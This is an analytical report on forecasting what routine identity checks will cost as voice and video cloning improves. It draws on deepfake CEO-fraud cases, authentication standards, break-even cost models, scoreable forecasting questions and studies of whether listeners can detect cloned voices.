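# Forecasting the Cost of Routine Identity Checks as Voice and Video Cloning Improves

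## What identity checks are and what they cost

An identity check is any step a person or organisation takes to find out whether someone is who they claim to be. Some checks are formal, such as when a bank compares a passport with a selfie before opening an account, or a website asks for a password. Most are informal, such as recognising a colleague's voice on the telephone. Software can now imitate a known person's voice and face during a live call, which makes informal checks less reliable, so organisations that relied on them have to decide whether to pay for a replacement. Forecasting the cost of identity checks means estimating what the replacement costs, how often people will use it, and when they will stop accepting a remote caller's identity without it.

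In this report, a remote interaction is a phone call, video call or voice message. Default trust means acting on a remote request because the voice or face seems right, without a separate check.

### A call to the accounts department

A clerk in a company's accounts department gets an email from the chief executive about a confidential deal. Then a caller who sounds like the chief executive asks for help with a large payment.

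US prosecutors say that calls like this cost companies worldwide $129 million. Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested three people between June and September 2026, and extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the indictment, as described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group emailed accounting staff in the chief executive's name, then followed up with a phone or video call in which software mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes face. They then referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm. One of the accused allegedly played the lawyer from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates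 the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026 and lists six of the losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These are allegations, and the accused have not yet stood trial.

A clerk in this position can use five things to check a caller's identity: the voice, the displayed phone number, what the caller knows, any device the caller can prove they hold, and a second communication channel.

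The clerk recognises the voice without effort and without intending to. This check failed in 2019, in what is usually considered the first case of its kind. ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* recounts that the head of a British subsidiary sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account because he thought he was speaking to the boss of the German parent company. Computing's *Cyber criminals use AI to mimic CEO's voice and trick manager* adds that he heard a familiar voice and suspected nothing.

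The fraudsters called him again for more money, and this time he noticed that the call came from Austria and refused. The displayed number can therefore help, but only if the caller has not falsified it. Internet calling services and specialised apps let a caller show almost any name or number, and Europol's *Position Paper on Caller ID Spoofing* describes the practice as easy to do and difficult to investigate. In July 2021 the Finnish operator Elisa found that up to 90% of weekday calls from abroad were fraudulent, most of them showing local numbers. Phone networks have since built systems that check whether a caller has the right to use a number. As industry stakeholders pointed out to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), even a perfect system of this sort can detect only whether the number is false, not whether the caller is honest.

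Shared knowledge is weaker proof of identity than it seems. The caller may know the auditor's name and the date of the last board meeting, but so does anyone who has been reading the company's email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the identity guidelines for federal systems, no longer accepts security questions. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret". People also give the same answers to many sites, so a leak from one site exposes the answers they use on the others.

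A device gives better evidence. A passkey, for example, is a cryptographic key held on a person's phone or computer. The device can prove that it holds the key without sending a secret, and nobody can reconstruct the key from recordings of its owner. But an ordinary phone call gives the clerk no such proof. The caller would have to sign in somewhere, using a system the company had already set up.

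The clerk's remaining option is to use a second channel by hanging up and calling the number in the company directory. This is a callback, one form of out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a second channel that the requester did not supply or control. The protection comes mostly from that condition. In the New York case, the fraudsters supplied a kind of second channel themselves, the fake lawyer. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* describes the same weakness in the loss of €95 million from an Italian bank, where a message on another service accompanied the cloned voice.

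The device and the callback are therefore the only two of the five checks that do not rely on something an impostor can imitate or look up. They are also the two that take time or preparation.

### Proofing, authentication and the free check

Organisations check identity at two moments. Identity proofing establishes who a new customer, employee or witness is, usually once, from documents and records. Authentication confirms that a returning person is the one already enrolled.

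NIST's *Glossary* divides identity proofing into several steps. The organisation works out who the applicant claims to be, checks whether the documents are genuine and accurate, and then checks whether the applicant is the person the documents describe. The applicant supplies the evidence, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), so a forger can choose what to submit. If the applicant passes, the organisation enrols them and links their account to an authenticator, which is something they possess and control, such as a password or a key. On each later visit, the organisation authenticates them by checking that they control the linked authenticator.

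An impostor who gets past authentication gains access to one existing account, but one who gets past proofing receives a genuine credential in a false name, and even flawless authentication will then keep letting the wrong person in. An organisation can afford to spend a good deal on proofing because it happens once in a relationship that may last years, whereas authentication may happen every day and has to be cheap.

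The company already knows who its chief executive is, so the clerk only has to authenticate the person speaking. Recognising the voice has done this for free. Enrolment took place over months of meetings, the clerk's memory holds the reference copy, and the comparison happens during a conversation that had to take place anyway. This protected the company for years only because good mimics were scarce.

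Cloning lets strangers rebuild a person's voice from recordings. The owner then no longer controls the voice, so it fails the basic requirement for an authenticator. In a 2025 experiment reported in Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026), listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. NIST's current guidelines forbid voice comparison for authentication. They permit face comparison, but only together with a physical authenticator.

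### Three ways to counterfeit a caller

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, made from recordings of it. It fools listeners and can fool software that compares voices. It doesn't defeat a callback to the person's known number, because the real person still answers that phone.

A live face swap replaces a person's face with someone else's during a video call while keeping the person's own expressions and movements. It defeats recognition by sight, including the common precaution of asking a suspicious-seeming caller to turn on the camera. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) surveyed 17 face-swapping tools, collected up to April 2025. None had built-in voice cloning, so imitating someone's voice as well as their face required a separate program.

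An injection attack feeds video or audio into a checking system in place of the camera or microphone signal. The injected material may be a face swap, a clone or an old recording. The attack is meant to defeat the liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera or microphone at that moment. That check is of little use if the video or audio never came through the camera or microphone.

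Fraudsters combine the techniques to beat remote proofing. In the World Economic Forum's description, the attacker obtains a stolen or AI-generated identity document, makes a face swap to match its photograph, and injects the result when the system asks for a live selfie. Of the eight injection tools in the survey, three were free and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most of the tools coped badly with unpredictable prompts and with apps that inspect the device, though the survey predicts that this barrier will weaken.

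### The parts of the cost

When default trust is no longer enough, somebody has to pay for a formal check, and the vendor's listed fee is only part of the cost.

| Part of the cost | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fees | A charge for each document scan or selfie comparison | The organisation that orders the check |
| Staff time | The clerk's callback; a reviewer's look at a doubtful video | The employer |
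| The customer's time | Finding a passport, repeating a selfie, waiting on hold | The customer |
| Genuine people turned away | A real account holder whom the software rejects | The customer loses the service, and the organisation may lose the customer |
| Fixed systems and training | Integration, certification, practice drills | The organisation or its vendor, however few checks it runs |
| Fraud that still gets through | A payment to an impostor who passed the check | Whoever the liability rule names |

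Vendor fees and staff time are the easiest costs to measure because they appear in the accounts. They also affect each other. The World Economic Forum advises sending suspicious sessions to human reviewers, so an organisation that buys a cheap product that flags too many sessions may lose what it saves in fees to reviewers' wages.

The time customers spend on identity checks isn't recorded in anyone's accounts, so an organisation that minimises its own costs will tend to use that time freely, at least until customers start to leave.

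A false alarm occurs when a check wrongly flags or rejects a genuine person or request. For biometric authentication, NIST recommends a false rejection rate below 5%. A system at that limit would turn away 50 of every 1,000 genuine attempts. Most of those people try again or use another method, so they usually lose a minute and feel some irritation, but a few will be locked out of something they need. The software accepts a sample if its similarity to the stored reference is above a chosen threshold, and a stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine people. The companion standard, that the system may wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone, so it offers no assurance against a clone.

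Some fixed costs are easy to overlook. NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user, so an organisation that adopts face comparison under NIST's guidelines has to maintain two systems. Certification is another fixed cost, because vendors that want it have to do the engineering before they sell any checks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has issued new criteria for their latest revision, which adds requirements on injection attacks. Such costs depend more on attackers' progress than on the number of customers.

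Fraud that gets through belongs on the list because no check catches everything. Its expected size, per request, is

fraud rate × share of frauds the check misses × sum at stake

where the fraud rate is the share of requests of a given kind that are fraudulent before any check is made. Take some invented numbers: one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the check misses one fraud in ten, and the typical payment is $50,000. The expected loss is then 50 cents a request, against $5 with no check at all.

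Who bears that loss depends on the liability rule, which may be set by law, regulation or contract. NIST observes that the risk of an authentication error typically falls on the organisation that runs the check, others that rely on its result, and the person whose identity is at issue. This matters for forecasting because the party that could prevent a fraud by paying for a better check is often not the party that loses the money, so nobody may buy it even when its total benefit would exceed its cost.

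### The price of one check and total spending

The price of one check is the sum of the first five parts in the table, with fixed costs spread over all the checks an organisation makes. The price excludes fraud that still gets through, because that is a loss and not something the organisation buys. Total spending is the price multiplied by the number of checks.

Price and spending can move in opposite directions, and fixed costs alone are enough to make them do so. If *F* is the fixed cost per year, *v* the cost that each additional check brings with it, and *n* the number of checks, then

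price of one check = *v* + *F*/*n*

total spending = *vn* + *F*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company receives 10,000 payment requests a year by phone. It checks the 1,000 largest and handles the rest on default trust. With fixed costs of $20,000 plus $4 per check, it spends $24,000 in total, and each check costs an average of $24. If the company stops trusting voices and checks all 10,000 requests, the average falls to $6 without any cut in vendor fees or improvement in technology, but total spending rises to $60,000.

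The price per check can also rise while total spending falls. Suppose the company later bans payment requests by phone except for 200 emergencies a year, and checks each of those thoroughly for an extra $60. The price per check rises to $160, and total spending falls to $32,000.

In the first change, from 1,000 checks to 10,000, the average price of a check fell from $24 to $6, but the company's spending per request rose. Before the change, 9,000 of the 10,000 requests went through because the voice was familiar. These cost nothing, and the $24 average left them out because nobody counted them as checks. Spread over all 10,000 requests, spending was $2.40 each before the change and $6 after it. A forecast that identity checks will become "cheaper", without specifying the measure, could therefore be right about the price per check and wrong about the cost per request.

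## Stating the question so that it can be scored

A forecast of timing needs the same care over definitions. If the question is "When will remote interaction lose default trust?", two people could look at identical facts in 2030 and disagree about whether it had happened. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a simpler example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could be months apart.

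*‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends the "clairvoyance test" that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, suggests for forecasting questions. To pass, a question should be one that someone who could see the future would be able to answer definitely. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline.

The question about trust fails too, because today's evidence supports several answers. Lindberg (2026), in *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*, reports that 82% of 1,614 US adults had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. On that measure trust has already gone, but the survey comes from Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, and ignoring an unknown number is different from doubting a voice that sounds right. Companies seem to have lost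 much of their trust too. AFP (2026), the US association for corporate treasury staff, found that 94% of organisations verify transfer requests by calling the payee on a number from official records. Yet Piedmont Advantage Credit Union planned to trust voices more, telling customers in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that from the beginning of 2026 their voices would replace passwords and security questions for identifying them on the phone.

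The forecasting site Metaculus calls resolution criteria the backbone of a question, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* defines them as the statement of how and when the question will resolve. For the cost of routine identity checks, the criteria need to specify a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source that will settle the answer.

The forecaster gives a probability that the answer is yes. A common score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%, so it helps to ask several questions and repeat them for later years.

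### Five questions

Each question is about the situation on 31 December 2029. Surveys covering 2029 will come out during 2030, so it should be possible to score every question by the end of that year. The thresholds are judgments about when a practice has become normal, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Setting | Quantity | Threshold for "yes" | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
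| Large business payments | Share of firms whose written policy forbids paying $100,000 or more on a phone or video call alone, whoever the caller seems to be | 90% or more | AFP's annual survey, with this item added |
| Bank call centres | Number of the ten largest US retail banks whose public pages offer voice recognition as a way to identify callers | Two or fewer | The banks' own pages on the closing date |
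| Remote hiring | Share of employers with fully remote jobs that require a meeting in person, or a document check plus a liveness check, before a new hire gets access to company systems | 50% or more | A survey of at least 400 US hiring managers |
| Court proceedings | Number of US jurisdictions (50 states and the federal courts) whose evidence rules require more than a witness's recognition of a voice or face once the other side shows reason to suspect fabrication | Five or more | The published rules |
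| Calls between relatives | Share of US adults who have agreed a code word with a close relative for checking calls | 50% or more | A national poll of adults |

The business question needs a new survey item because the existing ones don't cover calls that seem to come from the chief executive. AFP's 94% is the share of organisations that call the organisation receiving the money, and the 91% is the share that prohibit staff from starting a payment based on an email or other less secure message. A firm could follow both practices and still pay in response to such a call. If AFP doesn't add the item, the forecaster can commission a survey with the same wording.

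Those neighbouring figures suggest that the written-policy threshold is already close, at least among large firms, since about 59% of AFP's 465 respondents came from organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more. Even with a random sample of that size, a true figure of 90% could produce a survey result anywhere from about 87% to 93%, so the criteria should state that the published figure decides the outcome. A written policy also doesn't show whether staff follow it. The share of firms using passcodes known to both parties in a transfer, 42% in AFP's survey, is a useful second measure because it has much further to rise, though a firm with good callback procedures might never need passcodes.

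A call centre agent has usually never spoken to the customer before, so software recognises the voice instead. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* describes how the Irish bank records a customer saying "My Voice is my Password", then compares later callers with the stored voiceprint and produces a confidence score. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" this method. Banks' public pages are an imperfect way to find out whether they agree with him, because a bank that does may still keep the voiceprint as one signal among several. But banks keep the details private, and the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, in a complaint against Halifax, did not think it unreasonable for a bank to decline to discuss its security systems. The forecaster should also count how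 many of the ten banks offer voice recognition on the day the question opens. If only two do, the question is already settled and needs a lower threshold.

Surveying the banks directly would avoid some of this guesswork. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) draws on 403 survey responses. Some respondents named mandatory callbacks and PIN codes as remedies for wire fraud, but the report does not count the institutions that use them. Its margin of error is six percentage points, so a change between two such surveys would have to exceed about eight and a half points to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

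The hiring criterion has to specify when the check happens, because an employer that asks for documents a month after handing over a laptop and passwords has relied on default trust for that month. The court question counts only rules in force, not proposals or individual judges' orders, because anyone can read a rule and see whether it meets the test. The Federal Rules of Evidence have long allowed a witness who has heard a person speak before to identify that person's voice in a recording.

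For relatives, a survey could ask whether people have agreed a code word, which they will know, rather than whether they *would* check a suspicious call, which invites flattering answers. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) describes a survey of 1,696 US adults that already asks about habits such as reusing passwords and answering unknown callers, so the code-word question would fit there. It could also fit in the poll behind AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026). The result could overstate or understate how many families check, because some will agree a word and forget to use it, and others will rely on hanging up and calling back.

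Three years is long enough for a source to disappear. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends naming a fallback for that case. It also covers organisations that survive but change their methods, so that their figures no longer match the original question. *Best practices for question writing* adds two more faults, "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions". The call-centre question could resolve spuriously if a bank redesigned its website and dropped its voiceprint page while still using voiceprints. A sensible rule is to fix the list of banks now, save the pages each year, and count a missing page as a withdrawal only if the bank confirms it or its enrolment line no longer offers the service.

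### When a check pays for itself

The five questions record what people do. Forecasting the answers requires some idea of why they would change, and the simplest is that people adopt a check when it saves more than it costs. For one request of a given kind, let

- *p* be the fraud rate,
- *L* the loss, after any recovery, if a fraudulent request succeeds,
- *d* the share of frauds the check stops,
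- *c* the cost of making the check,
- *f* the false-alarm rate, as a share of genuine requests,
- *h* the cost of one false alarm.

With no check, the expected loss is *pL*. With the check, the organisation pays *c* every time, still loses *L* in the frauds the check misses, and pays *h* whenever it wrongly stops a genuine request. The expected cost is then

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fh*

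The check pays when this is smaller than *pL*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fh*

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is what it costs, including the trouble it causes honest people. Dividing by *pd* gives the break-even value, the stake above which the check is worthwhile:

break-even value = [*c* + (1 − *p*)*fh*] / (*pd*)

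In an illustrative case, a callback costs $6, for about ten minutes of a clerk's time at $36 an hour. It stops 90% of frauds and never causes a false alarm, and one request in 100,000 is fraudulent. Checking 100,000 requests costs $600,000 and stops, on average, 0.9 of a fraud, so the break-even value is $600,000 / 0.9, or about $667,000. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, stopping the same number of frauds takes a tenth as many checks, and the break-even value falls to about $67,000.

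False alarms can cost more than the check itself. If the check wrongly stops 5% of genuine requests and each mistake costs $200 in delay and apologies, false alarms add about $10 to the cost of every request. At the lower fraud rate, this raises the break-even value from $667,000 to about $1.78 million.

*L* is usually smaller than the payment, because banks can sometimes get money back. Fideuram, the Italian private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million to a cloned voice. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the amount still missing at about €36 million, a little under 40%. A firm that expected to lose 40% of a payment permanently would have an unrecovered loss of $667,000 only on a payment of about $1.67 million. But recovery varied widely in AFP's survey, where 30% of organisations hit by payments fraud recovered more than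 three quarters of the money and 20% recovered nothing. Among firms with revenue below $1 billion, 48% recovered less than a tenth, compared with 31% of larger ones. Other things equal, a small firm should therefore start checking at a lower payment size than a large one.

### Why the largest sums come first

Turning the formula round gives the fraud rate at which a check starts to pay. With the same illustrative $6 callback and no false alarms, it is *c*/(*dL*):

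| Unrecovered loss if the request is fraudulent | The check pays once fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 request in 750,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 request in 7,500 |
| $500 | 1 request in 75 |

If better cloning gradually raises the fraud rate, the $5 million transfer becomes worth checking long before the $500 one. The same treasurer can sensibly call back about an acquisition but act on a colleague's voice alone for a small refund. Default trust therefore ends at different times across settings, and across requests within one setting, so a single average date would describe none of them well.

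The fraud rate also depends on the kind of request. Most calls from a daughter are really from her, but a stranger's call demanding ransom for her is more likely to be fraudulent. BBC (2026) describes a mother whose caller demanded $7,500 for her son's safety while the son was at a football game. With the illustrative callback, checking a $7,500 demand is worthwhile if more than one such demand in 1,125 is false. An expert in the same article shares a password with his wife and uses it when either of them gets an unusual call, which is roughly consistent with the break-even rule. People may therefore keep trusting routine family calls by default indefinitely, but default trust in a relative's urgent demands for money ought to end early.

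Hiring and courts fit the pattern less neatly. The stake in a hiring check is whatever an impostor could steal or damage with a staff account, possibly over years, so even an expensive check at the start costs little by comparison. In court, a false alarm means excluding a genuine recording, which can make an honest party lose the whole case. Suppose *h* is as large as *L* and the check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine recordings. Then, with *d* still at 0.9, the check is not worth running at any stake unless more than about 1.1% of recordings are fake. A larger sum in dispute doesn't change this, because it raises both sides of the inequality together. Courts could therefore have good reason to keep accepting familiar voices after banks have stopped.

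### Where the rule misleads

Fraudsters can change their targets in response to the rule, so the fraud rate can change. If a company calls back on every payment above $667,000 and a criminal group finds out, the group's next request will be for $600,000. If the fraud rate just below that threshold rises to one in 10,000, the break-even value drops to $67,000 and the company has to lower the threshold. Checking a random sample of smaller payments makes the threshold harder to exploit. Finding few frauds among checked payments doesn't prove that the check is unnecessary, because the check may be deterring fraudsters.

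Fraudsters also try to change *d*. One organisation in AFP's survey received new bank details by email from someone posing as a client, and its accounts staff called the number in that email to confirm them. The call took as much work as a genuine check but did not stop the fraud. The organisation kept its money only because its system failed to record the new details properly and the fraudulent account later turned out not to accept wire transfers.

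Rare, very large losses make *L* hard to estimate. Imagine that 99 frauds in 100 cost $20,000 and the other costs $50 million. The average is about $520,000, but a firm with records of 50 frauds has a 60% chance of never having seen a $50 million loss, and would put *L* at $20,000, 26 times too low. This is less of a problem for a payments clerk, because the request states the sum. A help-desk worker who resets a password over the phone can't see what the caller will do with it. A firm that one bad loss would bankrupt shouldn't rely on the average, and should check even below the break-even value.

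The party paying for the check does not always bear the full loss. If a bank pays for the callback but bears only a fifth of the loss under the liability rule, its break-even value is five times higher, about $3.3 million in the example instead of $667,000. The bank then has no financial reason to check payments between those two amounts.

Checks can also burden the other party. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025) describes a New Zealand man's complaint that his bank's stricter authentication treated older people unfairly. The ombudsman sided with the bank, which had offered alternatives by phone and at a branch. But the bank's *c* excludes the time a customer spends going to a branch, so the bank may check too much. One large US credit union told Federal Reserve Financial Services that more secure systems are less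 convenient for account holders.

Finally, people skip checks that are plainly worth making, because checking feels rude. Callers imitated Jennifer DeStefano's 15-year-old daughter and demanded a ransom. DeStefano later asked a US Senate subcommittee how often anyone had stopped a loved one in despair to validate their identity, and answered "more than likely, never", as quoted in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. A marketing professor interviewed by Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

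Checking a request is also harder when it appears to come from a superior. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts how Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent group, then a call in the voice of a lawyer he knew personally. The sum was normal for that kind of operation. Even if only one such request in a million were false, a callback that took a few minutes and stopped 90% of frauds would have been worth about €32 in expected savings, based on the €36 million still missing. But Molesini would have had to question the head of the group about an urgent deal.

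Molesini then told his finance director to send the money. That instruction was genuine, so a callback from the finance director to Molesini would have confirmed it. Sign-off by senior management, which 94% of the organisations in AFP's survey require above a certain sum, has the same weakness when the fraudsters have deceived the senior manager. The callback has to go to the person who supposedly made the original request. Requiring this callback every time also makes it less awkward, since the caller is following procedure and isn't accusing anyone.

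## Measuring how well a live caller can be imitated

The break-even value of a check falls as the fraud rate rises, and people usually expect more fraud because imitation keeps improving. The software can improve by responding faster, needing less recorded speech, costing less, or fooling more listeners. Further improvement in some of these areas would now make little difference.

### How live voice conversion works

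A cloned voice can come from text-to-speech, which starts with typed words, or from voice conversion, which starts with someone talking. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the usual design for conversion. One part of the software works out what the speaker is saying and discards most of what makes the voice recognisable. Another part turns the result back into speech in the target's voice, which is what the person at the other end of the call hears.

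On a live call, voice-cloning software has to work on slices of sound lasting a few hundredths of a second, with almost no access to what comes next. Developers simplify the software to make this possible, often by training a small, fast model to imitate part of a large, slow one. King lists systems with claimed delays of 24, 50 and 71 milliseconds, and considers 50 low enough for ordinary conversation.

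*Zero-VC* (2026) reports a delay of 20 milliseconds, compared with 40 to 60 for similar designs. This counts only the wait built into the design, but computing adds little because a server processor needs about 0.06 seconds for each second of speech. *TVTSyn* (2026) reports a delay of about 79 milliseconds on a graphics card and 132 on an ordinary processor, and describes both as fast enough for live use. On the ordinary processor, however, the software took 1.2 seconds to convert each second of speech, so it would fall further behind the longer the impostor talked. The system in *X-VC* (2026) works on a longer stretch of sound at a time, which makes the voice steadier from one slice to the next but takes more computing time than the fastest rival.

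None of these figures includes the delay added by the phone network. Even so, delay is no longer much of an obstacle to voice cloning on a call, so a fall from 70 milliseconds to 20 would be a poor reason to raise a fraud forecast.

The need for speed does leave a flaw that a victim could notice. King explains that because the software can't look ahead, it copies the impostor's rhythm and makes only simple changes to pitch. The clerk in the accounts department would hear the chief executive's voice with the impostor's pauses, emphasis and choice of words. The chief executive's spouse might find that odd, but a clerk who has heard the chief executive at two company meetings probably wouldn't.

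### Clips, live impostors and automated callers

In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The recording was 40 seconds long, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). A prerecorded clip can't answer questions, but its maker can generate each sentence many times and keep the best version. A live impostor gets only one attempt at each sentence, so a live clone will sound worse than the best clips.

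An automated caller can hold a conversation without a human impostor, using a language model to compose each reply and text-to-speech software to speak it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments in which one such system, ViKing, got sensitive information out of people at "substantial rates". The paper also describes ScamAgent, which keeps track of a conversation over several turns.

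The difference matters for a forecast because it changes how much labour each call takes. A live impostor can make only one call at a time. Someone running an automated caller can make as many at once as the phone lines and computing budget allow, but the software has to handle follow-up questions, such as which invoice the call is about.

Nearly all the listening experiments described below used finished clips. Their results apply more directly to recordings and automated callers than to live conversion.

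### Recordings, money and skill

Text-to-speech systems can now imitate a voice from about three seconds of speech, though not completely. King points out that one well-known system, trained on 50,000 hours of recordings, could not reproduce a Scottish accent from a sample that short. Barrington and colleagues made their clones from two recordings per speaker. For *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) collected at least an hour of recordings of each of four newsreaders to make convincing copies of their voices.

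Reducing the amount of audio needed to clone a voice mainly adds possible targets who have published very little. A regional finance manager may have published only a voicemail greeting, while a chief executive who speaks on quarterly earnings calls has published an hour of audio and was already a possible target.

By 2024, a voice-cloning subscription cost as little as $5 a month, and the man who made the Biden audio received $150 for it, according to Barrington and colleagues. Training a speech model from scratch is expensive, and King's example took eight graphics processors a week. But a fraudster can quickly and cheaply adapt a published model to one voice. For video, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran two publicly available face-swapping tools on a machine with one consumer graphics card. Tools that feed a fabricated picture into a checking system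 can cost more, up to about $3,000 according to the World Economic Forum. Even that is small beside a $100,000 payment, so further price cuts would do little to encourage fraud against companies.

The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Gohsen and colleagues chose software that an attacker could train without expertise in AI. But they then compared versions of each voice by ear, removed noise and adjusted the sound by hand, which nobody can do during a live call. The rest of the fraud probably costs more: finding out who approves payments, playing the part, and moving the money afterwards. A better voice doesn't reduce any of those costs, although an automated caller could play the part.

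### Whether listeners can hear a fake

The largest listening test so far is an online game, described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players heard one clip at a time and could replay it before calling it real or fake. Each clip had an even chance of being real, and the fakes came from 138 systems, with the game choosing the harder ones more often. Players learned after each answer whether they were right. Müller and Choong compared the players' 35,532 judgments with those of 472 people who played the same game in 2021 with fakes from 13 systems.

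| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips correctly called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips correctly called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| All clips | 72.8% | 68.7% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing signs of synthesis. In their view, listeners increasingly distrust real speech.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because listeners who only became more suspicious would call more clips of both kinds fake, and their accuracy on fakes would rise. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such judgments, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. In its simplest version, listeners with the same ability as in 2021 who rejected 35.9% of real clips, as the 2026 players did, would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but the 2026 players caught only 71.2%. The fakes therefore probably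 became harder to tell from real speech too, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the figure for fakes.

The results for different kinds of software support this. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial systems, 65.9% of those from speech models built like language models, and 74.9% of those from older designs. They also called 35.9% of real clips fake, so they judged commercial clones to be fake only about 25 percentage points more often than real clips.

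The comparison with 2021 has weaknesses. The players chose to take part, were mostly young, and heard only English. The real clips came from different collections than in 2021. If the newer ones contain more background noise or flatter reading, players would have called more of them fake without having become more suspicious in daily life. Practice also helped. Accuracy rose from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% among people who played more than 15, but people on a real phone call don't get that kind of feedback. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.

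This accuracy is at least in line with other research. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a pooled estimate of 62% for fake audio, based on only eight results. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73% of the fakes.

A bigger difficulty is that half the clips in the game were fake. If one call in 10,000 were fake and people judged calls as they judged the clips, they would wrongly doubt about 5,000 genuine callers for every fake they caught. In practice people doubt far fewer calls, so they must also miss more fakes than the players did.

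If the growing distrust is real, it raises costs even if fraud doesn't increase. When an agent doubts a genuine customer, the customer has to repeat things, wait, or call again, and the company pays for the agent's time.

### Scam scripts, distraction and warnings

Bhatti and colleagues used the openings of scam calls, whereas the clips in the game had nothing to do with fraud. They wrote four scripts, about a bank, a tax debt, a lottery and a prize. A human and an AI voice each read every script once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 American listeners got 37.5% right.

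Bhatti and colleagues misleadingly describe this as worse than chance. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so picking at random among the three answers would score 33%. A more useful result is that listeners showed almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart once the researchers separated ability from bias. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones. Many listeners took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a real person, but the AI and human scripts contained the same hesitations. The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so its results may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. The AI voices were also generic and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew.

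Gohsen and colleagues tested whether divided attention makes clones harder to spot, as it might for a clerk who reads email during a call. Thirty people judged 24 clips of newsreaders with no distraction, and another 24 while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They got 68% right without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They got 75% right when the voice came with related news footage that never showed the speaker. That part came last, so practice may explain some of the gain, and it had only eight clips per person. The digits were a mild distraction, and 19 of the 30 people found judging clips no harder with them. An urgent demand from the head of the company could well have a larger effect.

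Warnings may not help much. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark any suspicious stretches in 20 recordings. They told some participants that a hostile group was targeting the platform and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. This difference had no overall effect on accuracy. They also report below-chance detection of wholly synthetic speech, but they scored each 0.2-second segment separately. A listener who marked only one odd word in a wholly fake recording would score badly despite correctly suspecting it, so that result isn't comparable with the others.

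### Recognising the person is a different task

The clerk normally asks whether the caller is the chief executive, not whether the voice is synthetic, and the two questions can have different answers. A human mimic has a real voice but is the wrong person. Someone with motor neurone disease who speaks through a clone of their own voice is the right person, even though the voice is synthetic. King notes that the term "voice cloning" probably comes from work for such patients. A clone can also sound perfectly human without sounding like its target.

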